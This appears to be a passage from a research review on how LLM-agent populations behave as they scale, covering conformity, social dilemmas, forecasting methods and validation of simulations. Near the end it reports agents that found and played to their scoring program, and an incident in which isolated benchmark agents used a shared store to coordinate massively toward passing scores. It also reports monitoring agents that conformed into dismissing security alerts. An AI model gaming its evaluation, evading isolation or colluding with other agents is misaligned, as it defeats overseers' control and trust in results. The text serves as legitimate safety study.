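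A majority force above 1 can sustain a majority, but unanimity requires a stronger force. At a majority force of β = 2, an agent disagrees with an otherwise unanimous group about 1.8% of the time. Twenty such agents will often be unanimous, but among 1,000, about 20 dissent at any given moment. Unanimity is likely only if the expected number of dissenters, roughly N × e<sup>−2β</sup>, is no more than about one. The majority force must therefore be at least ½ ln N, which is 1.5 for 20 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. Below this threshold, the average time to reach unanimity grows exponentially with N.

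Larger groups therefore need a stronger majority force, but for most models the measured force got weaker as the list of opinions grew. De Marzo and colleagues estimate that it falls below the required level at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it was still well above that level at 1,000 agents, the largest size they tested. These are old models, and the more capable ones generally stayed above the required level in larger groups, so the numbers probably don't apply to current systems.

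A group slightly above its critical size loses unanimity but still broadly agrees. By the researchers' formula, a group of 30 Llama agents at the critical size would still have about 96% of its members on the same side. Collapse into disagreement requires β to fall to about 1, which happened to some models only in still larger groups. The timing evidence is also thin for the largest groups, where the result for 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents comes from a single run. Two of five prompt wordings gave Llama a very different response curve, so its critical size may depend on the wording.

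Both studies used GPT-4o, with apparently opposite results. In the naming game, populations of 1,000 reliably agreed on a word, while in the opinion game, groups larger than about 80 were unlikely to reach unanimity. One obvious difference is that an agent in the naming game sees its last five meetings whatever the population size, while the list an agent sees in the opinion game grows with every additional agent.

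Two other differences make a direct comparison difficult. Naming-game agents earn points for matching, and Dolan (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* that De Marzo expects rewards to make coordination easier. The studies also define agreement differently. Flint and colleagues stop a run once 98% of recent meetings produced a match, so about 1% of agents could still be using the other word. In the opinion game, a single dissenter prevents agreement. Asking whether GPT-4o agents agree more easily in larger groups therefore makes little sense unless we specify what the agents see, what they gain and what counts as agreement.

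### Social dilemmas with 4 and 64 players

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied games in which each agent can do better for itself by making the group worse off. To make large groups practical to simulate, they had language models write a strategy in words and then turn it into a program. The programs played the games, so the researchers did not have to call a model in every round. They collected 9,216 programs from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, half written under instructions to be selfish and half under instructions to serve the group.

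The agents played three games. In the public goods game, agents can keep a point or contribute it, and everyone gets an equal share of double the total contributed. In the collective risk game, everyone gains two points if at least half the group gives up a point. In the common resource game, agents harvest from a stock that regrows unless they take too much.

The simulation had 512 users who each chose a model and an attitude, played in groups of 4 or 64, and tended to copy users who earned more. The table shows results averaged over the last 100 of 2,000 generations. A welfare score of 0% is the worst total the group could earn and 100% is the best.

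| | Public goods | Collective risk | Common resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare, groups of 4 | 65% | 57% | 91% |
| Welfare, groups of 64 | 4% | 23% | 15% |
| Users choosing the group-minded attitude, groups of 4 | 40% | 18% | 56% |
| Users choosing the group-minded attitude, groups of 64 | 11% | 9% | 19% |

Larger groups did much worse in all three games, even when the researchers changed how strongly users favoured successful strategies. Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups protect cooperation because some of them consist entirely of group-minded agents, who earn more than agents in other groups. If half the users are group-minded, a group of four has a one-in-16 chance of being entirely group-minded, while a group of 64 has essentially no chance.

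But the incentives also changed with group size. The public goods game doubles each contributed point and splits it equally among the group, so the contributor gets back 0.5 points in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64. It therefore loses 0.5 points by contributing in the small group and 0.97 in the large one. Keeping the loss at 0.5 would have required multiplying contributions by 32 instead of 2, and full cooperation would then have given each agent 32 points instead of 2. Changing the number of players in this game always changes either the loss from contributing or the gain from full cooperation.

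The other games have the same problem. In the collective risk game, if each of the other agents contributes with probability 1/2, one agent's contribution decides the outcome 37.5% of the time in a group of four, but only 10% of the time in a group of 64. In the common resource game, although the stock per agent is the same at both sizes, an agent that harvests intensively takes an extra 1/8 of a full stock in the small group and only 1/128 in the large one. An agent in the large group therefore has less reason to avoid damaging the stock.

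The result is still valid, and many real resources work this way. An assistant that shares an online service with thousands of others, for example, has little influence over it. But each member's influence shrank as the groups grew, so the result doesn't show that a larger group alone makes language models more selfish.

Another experiment shows the effect of the strategies more clearly because it fixed the mix of attitudes and did not let users copy each other. When every agent was group-minded, Claude and GPT programs achieved high welfare in the common resource game at every size from 4 to 256. Gemini programs did well in groups of four but reached only 50% in groups of 64. Testing only groups of four would have missed this difference. However, each program was written to work for any number of players, and a model told the group size was 64 might have produced a different strategy.

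### Larger in what respect?

Whether a larger population looks safer or more dangerous can depend on what the researcher holds fixed as it grows. In the Moran process, an option with a 5% advantage that starts with half the population becomes more likely to take over as the population grows. If it starts with a single agent, its chance of taking over falls from 12% with 10 agents to 5% with 1,000.

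*WolfSociety* (Zhang, Lu-Liang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast in a simulated financial market. Some agents spread false information to drive up a price, while the others talked and traded for 30 days. A run counted as a collapse if the false information spread widely and either prices or the market's ability to absorb trades was badly disrupted.

With 100 agents, the market collapsed half the time when 4.7% of them were harmful, or about five agents. With 2,000 agents, it collapsed as often when 2.2% were harmful, or 44 agents. Larger markets were therefore more vulnerable to a given share of harmful agents but less vulnerable to a given number. The share is more relevant if harmful agents come from a flaw that affects a fixed proportion of all agents, and the number is more relevant if they come from an attacker who can deploy only so many.

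The resources available to the agents also matter. Zhang and colleagues repeated their simulations with the market's total trading capacity held constant, growing with √N, and growing in proportion to N. Under all three rules, a fixed number of harmful agents did less damage in larger markets. Mori and Johnson, whose three or four agents shared one or two units of a resource, call for experiments with 100 to 1,000 agents. Anyone who runs those experiments will have to choose how much of the resource to provide, for example two units or 500 for 1,000 agents.

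The number of contacts per agent can matter more than the size of the population. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) asked a small open model whether it would share a political post, given how many of the accounts it followed had already shared it. When 2 of 10 had shared it, the model agreed at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 had, which is the same proportion, it agreed between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post.

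If a simulation grows from 11 agents to 101 and everyone follows everyone else, each agent's contacts rise from 10 to 100, and by these measurements posts could spread much more easily. If each agent still follows only ten others, its response to a given number of shares stays the same. In networks of 1,000 agents, Baumann and Starnini could use a mean-field model to predict how far posts spread, as long as it used responses measured for the right number of contacts. Predictions that averaged over the number of contacts were often wrong.

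If memory length is fixed, an agent's knowledge of the group becomes less complete as the group grows. An agent that remembers five meetings may remember meeting more than half the other members of a group of ten, but at most about 0.5% of a group of 1,000. Lengthening the memory changes the prompt, which may also change the agent's behaviour.

*Run length* is the easiest of these to overlook. In a run of 500 meetings between pairs, each of ten agents takes part in 100 meetings on average, while each of 1,000 agents takes part in one. The larger group would appear unable to agree because it had too little time. Flint and colleagues avoid this by measuring time in rounds of N meetings, which gives agents the same average number of meetings per round at every group size. The earlier experiments on semantic collapse had a similar problem. The largest groups talked for far fewer rounds, so any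 difference between them and the smaller groups could be due to size or to time.

Even equal time per agent may not be enough. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* describes populations that get stuck in *metastable* states, which last a very long time even though the agents would individually prefer something else. A small group may escape such a state through a chance run of choices, but in models of this type the expected time to escape usually grows exponentially with the number of agents, N. The fact that a group of ten corrects its own mistakes within an hour is therefore poor evidence that a group of 1,000 would do so within a year.

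### Which claims about size can we trust?

The safest claims are about sizes between the ones tested. GPT-4o populations choose "African" in 72% of runs with 10 agents and 98% with 100, and the share rises steadily with size, so the figure for 50 agents is almost certainly between the two. Interpolation becomes risky when the tested sizes are far apart. Testing Llama with only 2 and 24 agents would show that the preference between "straight" and "gay" reverses, but not that it reverses at six agents.

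Claims about the direction of a trend need less precision, but they still depend on what stayed fixed. For the games that Willis and colleagues studied, with each player's influence shrinking as the group grows, there is good evidence that welfare is lower in groups of 64 than in groups of 4. Two sizes cannot show whether the decline is gradual or sudden, or whether groups of 16 do worst. A researcher who wants to describe the shape of a trend should test at least five or six sizes, each a fixed multiple of the last (such as 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128), to cover small groups as well as large ones.

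A claim about arbitrarily large populations needs both a theory that explains why behaviour should stop changing as the population grows and simulations large enough to show that it has. For the naming game, the mean-field equations identify which outcomes are stable, but they ignore the fluctuations that dominate small groups, so they cannot show how many agents are needed before those fluctuations stop mattering. The simulations fill this gap by continuing well past the population size at which one word always wins. Together, the theory and simulations are good evidence about a population of ten million agents that follow the same tables and meet at random, but much weaker evidence about a deployed collective with mixed models and changing prompts.

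Claims are least reliable when they extend a curve past the largest size tested without a reason to expect it to continue. Zhang and colleagues fitted a curve to six market sizes, in which the share of harmful agents needed for a collapse falls in proportion to N<sup>−0.222</sup>, where N is the number of agents. Extending it from 2,000 agents to 10,000 would put the threshold at about 1.5%, or 150 harmful agents. That is a reasonable hypothesis to test on a larger market, but the fit does not establish that the same exponent holds beyond the sizes they simulated. Small Llama populations settled on "less" or "more", and a smooth curve fitted to them would not have predicted that larger ones would stop agreeing.

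## Can small runs forecast what larger populations will do?

Extending a curve past the largest population tested is risky because the curve doesn't explain why the agents behave as they do. A better method is to measure how an agent's choices depend on what it sees, calculate what a larger or altered group of such agents would do, and then simulate that group to check the prediction.

The measured relationship between what an agent remembers and how it answers is called a *response function*. For example, suppose agents remember their partners' last five answers, and an agent that remembers d yeses answers yes with probability 0.3 + 0.09d. If the whole group answers yes at rate m, an agent remembers 5m yeses on average, so it answers yes with probability 0.3 + 0.45m. The group settles where this probability equals m, which is at about 55%.

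If we replace 6 of 12 agents with agents that always answer yes, each remaining agent has 11 possible partners, of which six always answer yes and five do so at rate m. Solving m = 0.3 + 0.45(6 + 5m)/11 gives a forecast, without running the altered group, that the remaining agents will answer yes 69% of the time. For 24 such agents in a group of 48, the same calculation gives 68%.

### Twelve agents and a stubborn minority

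In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, Magistrali and Shani (2026) applied this method to agents that monitor security alerts. Each population had 12 agents running on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. All the agents saw the same alert, and each chose whether to escalate it to a human or dismiss it. They met in random pairs, with the same five-meeting memory and points for matching as in the letter game. After 15 rounds, the researchers replaced a minority of the agents with ones that always dismissed the alert.

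They measured the response function using only the rounds before the minority arrived. For each number d of remembered dismissals, from 0 to 5, they averaged the probability of dismissal that the model assigned. Call this average g(d). If k of the N agents always dismiss and the others do so at rate m, a randomly chosen partner dismisses with probability

φ = [k + (N − k − 1)m] / (N − 1).

The forecast is the value of m that solves

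m = Σ<sub>d</sub> C(5, d) φ<sup>d</sup> (1 − φ)<sup>5−d</sup> g(d),

where the sum runs over d from 0 to 5 and C(5, d) is the number of ways to place d dismissals in five memory slots. The terms before g(d) give the chance of remembering exactly d dismissals, assuming that the five memories are independent.

Magistrali and Shani made *sealed forecasts* for minorities of two, four and five agents, recording the predictions and the scoring rule before the runs. They kept the records in their own archive, not with an outside registry. These three forecasts used a slightly simpler φ that counts an agent among its own possible partners.

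| Agents that always dismiss | Forecast for the others | Measured, average of four runs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 12 | 59.9% | 60.6% |
| 4 of 12 | 65.4% | 65.8% |
| 5 of 12 | 68.0% | 68.5% |

All three forecasts were off by less than one percentage point, with an average error of 0.6 points. The scoring rule required only two of the three to be within five points, so guessing 65% every time would also have passed, with an average error of 2.9 points. Interpolation from runs with one, three and six stubborn agents is a harder baseline to beat, with average errors of 1.6 to 2.1 points. The response function beat it without using any decisions made under pressure, although the researchers had seen the runs used for interpolation when they chose the type of model.

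Some of this accuracy was luck, because two errors mostly cancelled out. With two stubborn agents, the others dismissed more often than g(d) predicted for the memories they had, which accounts for an error of 2.8 points. Their memories also differed from what the formula assumed, which accounts for an error of 2.0 points in the opposite direction.

### From 12 agents to 48

The researchers then used the same response function to forecast populations of up to 48 agents.

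| Share that always dismisses | 12 agents: forecast / measured | 24 agents: forecast / measured | 48 agents: forecast / measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7% / 52.8% | 53.7% / 52.7% | 53.7% / 53.0% |
| One third | 66.3% / 63.3% | 65.8% / 63.3% | 65.6% / 62.6% |
| Half | 71.7% / 68.8% | 71.0% / 68.1% | 70.7% / 67.4% |

Every forecast was within five points, but this was a fairly easy test of extrapolation. When any agent can meet any other and the stubborn share is fixed, the formula predicts that size hardly matters. Assuming that 48 agents would do the same as the 12-agent populations would have given an error of at most 1.4 points, compared with 3.3 for the formula.

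The forecasts were also consistently too high. Each had a range that should have contained the measured average 95% of the time, but in 8 of 12 conditions, including two repeat checks, the average fell below it. A straight line fitted to the same early decisions would have reduced the average error across sizes from 2.3 points to 1.0. But on the three original forecasts, the straight line did worse, with an average error of 1.7 points. The researchers compared the two methods only after they knew the outcomes, so they couldn't have used the comparison to choose between them.

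A reviewer may care less about the average than about whether the minority takes over. Magistrali and Shani call a population captured if at least 75% of the ordinary agents choose to dismiss at the end of three consecutive rounds. Their forecasts of capture were less reliable. With 48 agents, a third of them stubborn, the median capture time was 6 rounds, but the forecast range was 11 to 58. Random fluctuations shrank with population size about as fast as the theory predicts, but they were larger than forecast. One of eight populations of 12 met the definition of capture even though it had no stubborn agents.

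### Where the forecast could break

The formula could have two stable solutions, one with few dismissals and one with many. A temporary minority could then push the group into the state with many dismissals, where it would stay after the minority left. Magistrali and Shani rule this out for their fitted curve by multiplying the largest step between neighbouring values of g(d) by five, the memory length. The result is 0.904, and any value below 1 guarantees a single solution. But the 95% uncertainty interval runs from 0.783 to 1.021, and a value above 1 would remove the guarantee without proving that a second stable state exists.

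Their recovery experiments support the idea that there is only one stable state. After 5 or 30 rounds of pressure from six stubborn agents, the researchers replaced those agents with ordinary ones. Average dismissal returned to 52.9% and 53.1%, close to where it had started.

The largest step in g(d) depends on decisions by agents whose five memories are all dismissals. The data include only 185 such decisions, fewer than for any other situation. The formula predicts that an agent will be in this situation about 4% of the time before the minority arrives, but about 50% of the time when half the population always dismisses, so the forecast relies most heavily on these few decisions.

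This is a likely reason the method did badly on a second alert, which differed from the first only in one minor detail of the evidence. For this alert, the researchers had just 11 decisions by agents that remembered five dismissals. They forecast that the ordinary agents would dismiss the alert 43% of the time after 5 rounds of pressure and 48% after 30. The measured rates were 58% and 60%.

Both of these alerts were borderline, so dismissing them was not clearly wrong. In another test, an explicit rule prohibited dismissal. When six stubborn agents gave no reasons, the others dismissed the alert 1.1% of the time, close to the forecast. When the six gave reasons, the rate rose to 4.9%, while the forecast was about 1%. The forecast still counted as a success because it was off by less than five points, even though the actual rate was about five times the forecast. A five-point margin is far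 too wide for judging forecasts of rare failures.

All these populations ran on one 8-billion-parameter model, and the prompt rewarded agents for agreeing, so the results don't show how strongly agents would conform without that instruction. Magistrali and Shani also screened versions of Qwen, Phi and Gemma, but they made no forecasts for these models because most of the alerts got nearly the same answer every time, leaving no gradual response to measure.

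### Predicting agents and predicting groups

A surrogate that predicts individual agents well can still forecast their group badly. *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (Itkin, 2026) studied this problem using public data from *Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026). In those experiments, groups of 32 agents answered a maths question or took a position on a political statement, then exchanged messages with friendly and unfriendly neighbours for eight rounds.

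El and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts an agent's next opinion from its persona, the question and its neighbours' opinions. They graded it on a scale where always predicting no change scores 50 and perfect prediction scores 100. The formula scored 75 to 86 when given the group's true state before each prediction, and 61 to 77 when given only the starting opinions, so that it had to build on its own predictions. Groups with identical starting conditions often ended differently, so a model can at most forecast how often each outcome occurs.

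Itkin took 9,455 of these runs and compared simpler surrogate models given different information. Adding neighbours' opinions improved predictions of individual agents in all 16 combinations of model, question type and test. On average, it also improved group forecasts on new questions, but when the networks were new too, the average improvement was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

In one combination, the two rankings were exactly reversed. The table shows results for Llama agents discussing political statements on new networks. Lower values are better in both columns, and the group's average opinion is on a scale from −1 to 1.

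| What the surrogate knows about other agents | Error in predicting individuals (log loss) | Error in the group's average opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.224 | 0.171 |
| The group's average opinion | 0.183 | 0.421 |
| The group's average and the neighbours' opinions | 0.145 | 0.531 |

Itkin highlighted this case because it was so striking, which means it is not typical. But it shows that a researcher cannot choose the best surrogate for a group by checking only how well each one predicts individuals. The individual test uses situations that real agents produced. In a group forecast, the surrogate's early mistakes create new situations, which can lead to further mistakes in the same direction.

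Itkin also ran new groups of 16, 32, 64 and 128 agents, fitting the surrogates to groups of 16 and tuning them on groups of 32. Forecast errors did not consistently rise or fall with size. These runs lasted only three rounds, and for 9 of the 23 usable model-question pairs, every answer in the fitting run was the same. For those pairs, all the fitted surrogates made identical forecasts, so comparing them could not show which information mattered. Later experiments ran for up to 12 rounds, but the test groups had at most 64 agents. Itkin says that none of the studies is an asymptotic scaling experiment, meaning one that could show what happens as a population grows without limit.

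The final experiment used 24 new statements, with the surrogates and scoring rules fixed in advance. In earlier tests, adding past opinions seemed to improve forecasts for Qwen and worsen them for Gemma, but the new runs did not confirm this contrast. For Qwen, a model with only two numbers also beat an adjusted version of the network surrogate. The numbers were the chance that an agent currently answering yes would answer yes next, and the same chance for an agent currently answering no. Given three rounds of data, the two-number model forecast the next three with less than a tenth of the adjusted surrogate's squared error (0.0135 against 0.1443).

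### How small errors add up

A bound from Itkin shows why accurate individual predictions guarantee so little about a group. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* measures how far a surrogate's probabilities are from the true ones, in units called nats. If an agent has a 50% chance of choosing A and the surrogate puts it at 52.2%, the divergence is only about 0.001 nats.

But divergences add up over a run. With 100 agents making 50 decisions each, 0.001 nats per decision comes to 5 nats. *Pinsker's inequality* then limits how wrong the surrogate's average can be for any outcome between 0 and 1, such as the share of agents that fail. The limit is

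√(5/2) ≈ 1.58.

Two numbers between 0 and 1 can never differ by more than 1, so this guarantees nothing.

Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 would require a total divergence of no more than 0.02 nats, or 0.000004 per decision. The surrogate would then need to estimate a 50% chance to within about 0.14 percentage points. Getting the standard error that low would take about 125,000 replies from the language model for a single memory state. This calculation also assumes that agents acting in the same round choose independently, given the history so far. If they don't, a surrogate that draws their choices separately introduces further error.

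The bound describes the worst case, and the actual error can be far smaller. It depends on whether the group dampens mistakes or amplifies them. In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin gives a second bound that takes this into account. Suppose the surrogate adds an error of at most ε at each step, and each step multiplies any existing error by at most L. After T steps, the total error is at most

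ε(1 + L + L<sup>2</sup> + … + L<sup>T−1</sup>).

If ε is one percentage point and the run lasts 50 steps, the limit is about 10 points for L = 0.9 and 50 points for L = 1. For L = 1.1, it is over 1,000 points, which is too large to be useful. In the 12-agent alert populations, the fitted formula had an L of only 0.31 to 0.47 near the forecast rates, which helps explain why the forecasts of average behaviour stayed close.

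Copying can instead amplify small errors. In a Moran process with 100 agents, evenly split between A and B, A wins half the time if each change is equally likely to favour either option. A surrogate that puts the chance of a change favouring A at 52.2% would forecast that A wins 99% of the time. That error is only 0.001 nats, and it would barely matter in a group that dampens mistakes. Unfortunately, safety researchers are often most interested in groups that amplify small differences, because those groups can tip suddenly.

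### Errors that a larger population does not remove

Random variation between independent agents averages out as a population grows, but a mistake in modeling how agents respond may not. Suppose each agent acts with a probability equal to the square of a warning signal, and half the agents see a signal of 0.2 while the other half see 0.8. Then 4% of the first half and 64% of the second will act, or 34% overall. A surrogate that gives every agent the average signal, 0.5, predicts 25%. The error is nine percentage points whether there are 100 agents or a million.

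Itkin found an error of this kind using a response function fitted to DeepSeek's decisions about whether to work in a simulated economy. When each agent received a slightly different version of an economic signal, the error stayed at about 0.018 as the population grew from 100 to 3,200 agents. The theory predicts that when all agents receive the same signal, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of agents.

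Differences in how many contacts agents have can cause much larger errors. Baumann and Starnini calculated the error when a surrogate ignores these differences in networks where agents average seven contacts. The error was zero when every agent had exactly seven. As the contacts became more unequal, the average error in the share of agents reached by a post grew to between 17 and 30 percentage points, depending on the post. Using responses measured in one large group did not help. When the surrogate matched the fraction of contacts that had shared a post, almost any post spread through the whole network, and when it matched the number of contacts, hardly any did.

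### Simulating millions with a few hundred queries

Some researchers simulate much larger populations by using *representative agents*. In *On the limits of agency in agent-based models*, Chopra, Kumar and colleagues (2024) simulated all 8.4 million residents of New York City during the COVID-19 pandemic. They divided the residents into types by characteristics such as age and income, and asked GPT-3.5 several times whether a person of each type would go to work. They used the share of yes answers as the probability that a resident of that type would go, and the program drew a separate decision for each resident. Generating weekly decisions for the whole city took about 400 queries.

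The researchers also used representative agents to forecast infections and unemployment. They compared these forecasts with those from a simulation of 8.4 million residents following hand-written rules, and from a group of 300 residents for whom the model answered individually. After all three were fitted to real data, the representative agents had the lowest forecast errors. For unemployment, their mean squared error was 25, compared with 41 for the hand-written rules and 57 for the group of 300. This is good evidence that scaling up 300 residents can be a poor substitute for simulating a whole city. But the test used data about people, so it does not show that the method can forecast a collective of AI agents.

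The method assumes that everyone of the same type has the same probabilities. Suppose 10% of a type stays home each week. If everyone has an independent 10% chance every week, 88% will have stayed home at least once after 20 weeks. If the same tenth stays home every week, only 10% will have. The two populations look identical in any single week. AI agents that run on the same model with the same instructions may fit this assumption better than people do, but only until their memories diverge.

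The method also assumes that agents of the same type decide independently, given the information in the prompt. A software update that affects all the agents but is missing from the prompt would break this assumption. The simulation could then forecast the average failure rate correctly but miss the largest failures, because a large group of correlated agents can fluctuate as much as a small group does.

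Using only a few queries per type creates another error shared by all agents of that type. Chopra and colleagues used three in one of their main tests. If the true chance of an action is 10%, there is a 73% chance that all three answers will be no. The program would then give every agent of that type no chance of taking the action, even if there are a million of them. This may matter little for common actions, but it makes the method unsuitable for rare failures unless researchers use many more queries.

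### Which forecasts have been earned?

Magistrali and Shani's results support forecasts of average behaviour for one model and one borderline alert, in populations of up to 48 agents that meet at random, with likely errors of about three points. They fitted the response function to populations of 12 agents, so forecasting for 48 was a fourfold increase in size. Forecasting for 10,000 would be a further 200-fold increase. Such a forecast might still be accurate if the agents kept meeting at random and responding in the same way, but the experiments do not test this. The forecast failed on a nearly identical alert, so it should not be assumed to transfer to another task, even at the same population size.

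Baumann and Starnini covered a larger range by predicting the behavior of networks of 1,000 agents from the responses of single agents. Their agents had no memory and made one yes-or-no decision based on a post and two numbers. They point out that a correctly measured response should predict the behavior of such agents almost by construction. The result therefore supports forecasts for other simple agents when researchers know everything that influences the agents' choices, but it gives much less support to forecasts for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

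None of these studies justifies a forecast of how often rare failures will occur in a large collective, or how soon. The closest attempt, forecasting capture times, was already unreliable with 48 agents.

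## How can a simulation be checked against real AI collectives?

Magistrali and Shani tested their forecasts on populations they had simulated themselves. An accurate forecast for 48 simulated agents shows that a formula describes the simulation, but the simulation could still be poor at predicting how a company's agents behave. Validating a simulation means comparing it with the system it models, which requires data from outside the simulation. Researchers who simulate people have plenty of this data but still disagree about how to use it. Researchers who simulate AI collectives have very little, mostly about things that went wrong.

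### Five levels of validation

The thousand purchasing agents must settle on one of two message formats. A researcher could check a simulation of them at five levels. The middle three correspond to what Ye and colleagues call the micro, meso and macro levels.

| Level | Check for the purchasing agents | How a wrong model could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible appearance | Experienced buyers find the simulated messages realistic | Realistic messages can accompany unrealistic choices |
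| Single-agent behaviour | A simulated agent and a real one make the same choice after the same history | Different histories may arise in the real market |
| Interactions | Agents meet and influence each other as they do in the market | Small errors can build up over many meetings |
| Several group-level patterns at once | The final shares, the speed of agreement and the differences between markets all match | The modeller may have adjusted the model until they did |
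| Prediction of unseen data | The model forecasts a market that the modeller has not seen | The next market may be different again |

A model can be accurate about a group but not about its individual members, or vice versa. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), a group of language-model agents reproduced how cooperation among people declines and then levels off, but the individual agents did not match individual people. Itkin found the reverse, with surrogates that predicted individual agents better but their group worse.

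Matching a single group-level pattern is weak evidence that a simulation has the right mechanism, because different mechanisms can produce the same pattern. Suppose 90% of the purchasing agents end up using format A. They may have copied each other, or each may have worked out that A is cheaper. If they copied each other, format B should win in some other markets, and adoption should start slowly and then speed up. If A is cheaper, it should win everywhere, and adoption should be fastest at the start, when the most agents have yet to switch. A model that matches the final share, the results across markets and the adoption curve is much less likely to have the wrong mechanism.

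### What published simulations check

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, sorted the checks used in 35 studies of simulated people into five kinds. In 14 studies, a main check was whether the results resembled a well-known social pattern, such as an echo chamber. In 12, a main check was whether people or language models judged the agents believable, and in 12 it was a comparison with data from people. Comparison with another model was a main check in only two studies, and a test of internal consistency in one. Twenty-two studies relied mainly on subjective assessments, and 15 of these had no other evidence.

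Such assessments are unreliable because people without special training struggle to tell AI-generated text from human text, and language models tend to favour their own output. Resemblance to a known pattern is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the language model may be reproducing a pattern described in its training data.

Even studies with objective data often checked the wrong thing. If a simulation is meant to show how a recommendation algorithm affects a social network, checking whether agents share the posts they see as often as real users do would be more useful than checking whether the posts sound human. Larooij and Törnberg therefore propose three minimum conditions: the check should test the mechanism or outcome the model is meant to study, the evidence should come from outside the model, and the results should hold over several runs.

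Most of the studies relied on a single run, partly because of cost. By the review's estimate, one run with 100 agents and 100,000 model calls cost about $5 with OpenAI's cheapest model in June 2025. Trying ten values of each of two parameters, with ten runs per combination, would have cost $5,000. With the more capable GPT-4.1, a run cost $100, so the same experiment would have cost $100,000 (the review gives half a million dollars, which appears to be a mistake).

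One researcher classified all the studies, and the search ended in March 2025. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a newer review of 21 studies, found a similar weakness. Most of the studies compared average behaviour with real data, but fewer than half checked how much the agents differed from each other. Most that checked found less variation than among people. In one number-choosing game, for example, GPT-4 and people both favoured 33, 50 and 66, but GPT-4 chose other numbers much less often than people did. Wu and colleagues recommend that researchers whose agents are too uniform limit their claims to qualitative patterns in the group.

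Uniform simulated agents may accurately represent an AI collective, since a thousand deployed agents may well run on the same model. A researcher still has to check that the simulated agents are as alike as the real ones, because correlation between agents has a large effect on rare failures.

### Do realistic agents make a realistic group?

In *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, Yiming Li and Dacheng Tao argue that an agent that sounds like a voter may still decide differently from one, and that even agents that decide correctly will produce the wrong group behaviour in the wrong surroundings. The same people can reach different outcomes under a different voting rule, recommendation algorithm or moderation policy. If simulated agents only exchange messages, the modeller can represent such a policy only as an instruction in the agents' prompts.

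Li and Tao also warn that the outcome can depend on who acts when, what each agent knows at the start, and how many agents the modeller includes. Shrinking a population in proportion can remove the few members who matter most. If one agent in a thousand can start a cascade, a random sample of 50 has only about a 5% chance of including one.

Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) give the main defence of these simulations in *Position*. They accept that language models' answers are too uniform, too agreeable and sometimes biased, but think these problems can be solved. Their best evidence comes from 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. GPT-4's predictions of the average treatment effects had a correlation of 0.91 with the actual effects, after adjustment for measurement error. Anthis and colleagues describe this as 91% of the variation, but a correlation of 0.91 corresponds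 to about 83%. Ordinary people's predictions of the same effects had a correlation of 0.84. In another study, simulations based on long interviews with 1,052 people predicted their survey answers 85% as well as the people's own answers from two weeks earlier did.

These results concern people answering questions separately, so they support the simulations only for individuals and average responses. They provide no evidence about what happens when the simulated people influence each other. Li and Tao's objection therefore still applies to simulations of groups.

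The two sides disagree less about what to do next. Anthis and colleagues recommend using current simulations only for pilot and exploratory studies, and want researchers to register predictions before collecting the human data to test them. Li and Tao want researchers to change one part of the simulated environment at a time and see whether the outcome responds as it should. A simulation could pass one test and fail the other, so a strong claim about a group needs both.

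### When the agents are the real ones

Researchers studying AI collectives can avoid much of this dispute by running the same model that a company deploys, but that model can behave very differently when its surroundings change slightly.

*Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) gave each of four agents an arithmetic problem and a place to store notes. All four shared the same store, but the prompt presented it as part of the agent's own workspace and never mentioned other agents. Two of the agents had halves of the same problem. In one run, one could work out 34 and the other 39, and both had to report the product, 1,326. Neither could do so without finding the other's note.

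When the prompt included the phrase "check your workspace again before submitting", at least one of the agents running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra read another's note in all 50 runs. After the researchers removed the phrase, this happened in only one run out of 50. All the agents still looked at the store at the start, when it was empty, but they almost never looked again after the others had written something. A second researcher rebuilt the experiment from a written description, without seeing the original program, and got the same two figures.

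A company might add or remove such a phrase without much thought. The software around the model also affected the results. Abrahamsson and colleagues found that a stricter rule for reading the agents' replies could change a model's measured behaviour, and that one model's rate of reading others' notes was 28 percentage points lower in the rebuilt version.

The length of a run could matter just as much. These agents had at most 20 steps. Suppose an agent without the reminder has a 2% chance of looking again during any 20 steps. Over 2,000 steps, it would have an 87% chance of looking again at least once, assuming each stretch of 20 is independent. A short experiment could therefore make a shared store look safe even though agents that work for days would probably discover it.

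Deployed agents may also have more tools, different incentives and partners that run on other models. A web browser gives an agent many more ways to find other agents than a store with four commands does. An agent with an impossible task also has more reason to look for help than an agent with an easy one.

Agents may also behave differently if they suspect a test. Slocum, Palan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI-HuggingFace*, rebuilt parts of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face and found that their agents often described the task as artificial. They most often guessed that the researchers were testing whether the agents would make up data when a task was impossible. Some agents found the program that scored them and changed their behaviour to suit it. The researchers excluded runs in which agents had read that program, which also removed some of the most resourceful agents from the results.

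This kind of suspicion usually makes a simulation less like the real system. The Hugging Face attack is an exception because OpenAI's agents knew they were taking a test.

### The Hugging Face incident

The most detailed public record of a large AI collective comes from an investigation by two METR investigators and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. In early July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity benchmark and meant to keep them isolated from each other. Many had tasks that nobody could complete in the intended way, which gave them a reason to look for another way to get a passing score.

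The agents all got software from the same internal store, and some noticed traces that others had left there. On July 8, one agent used the store to post a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR.

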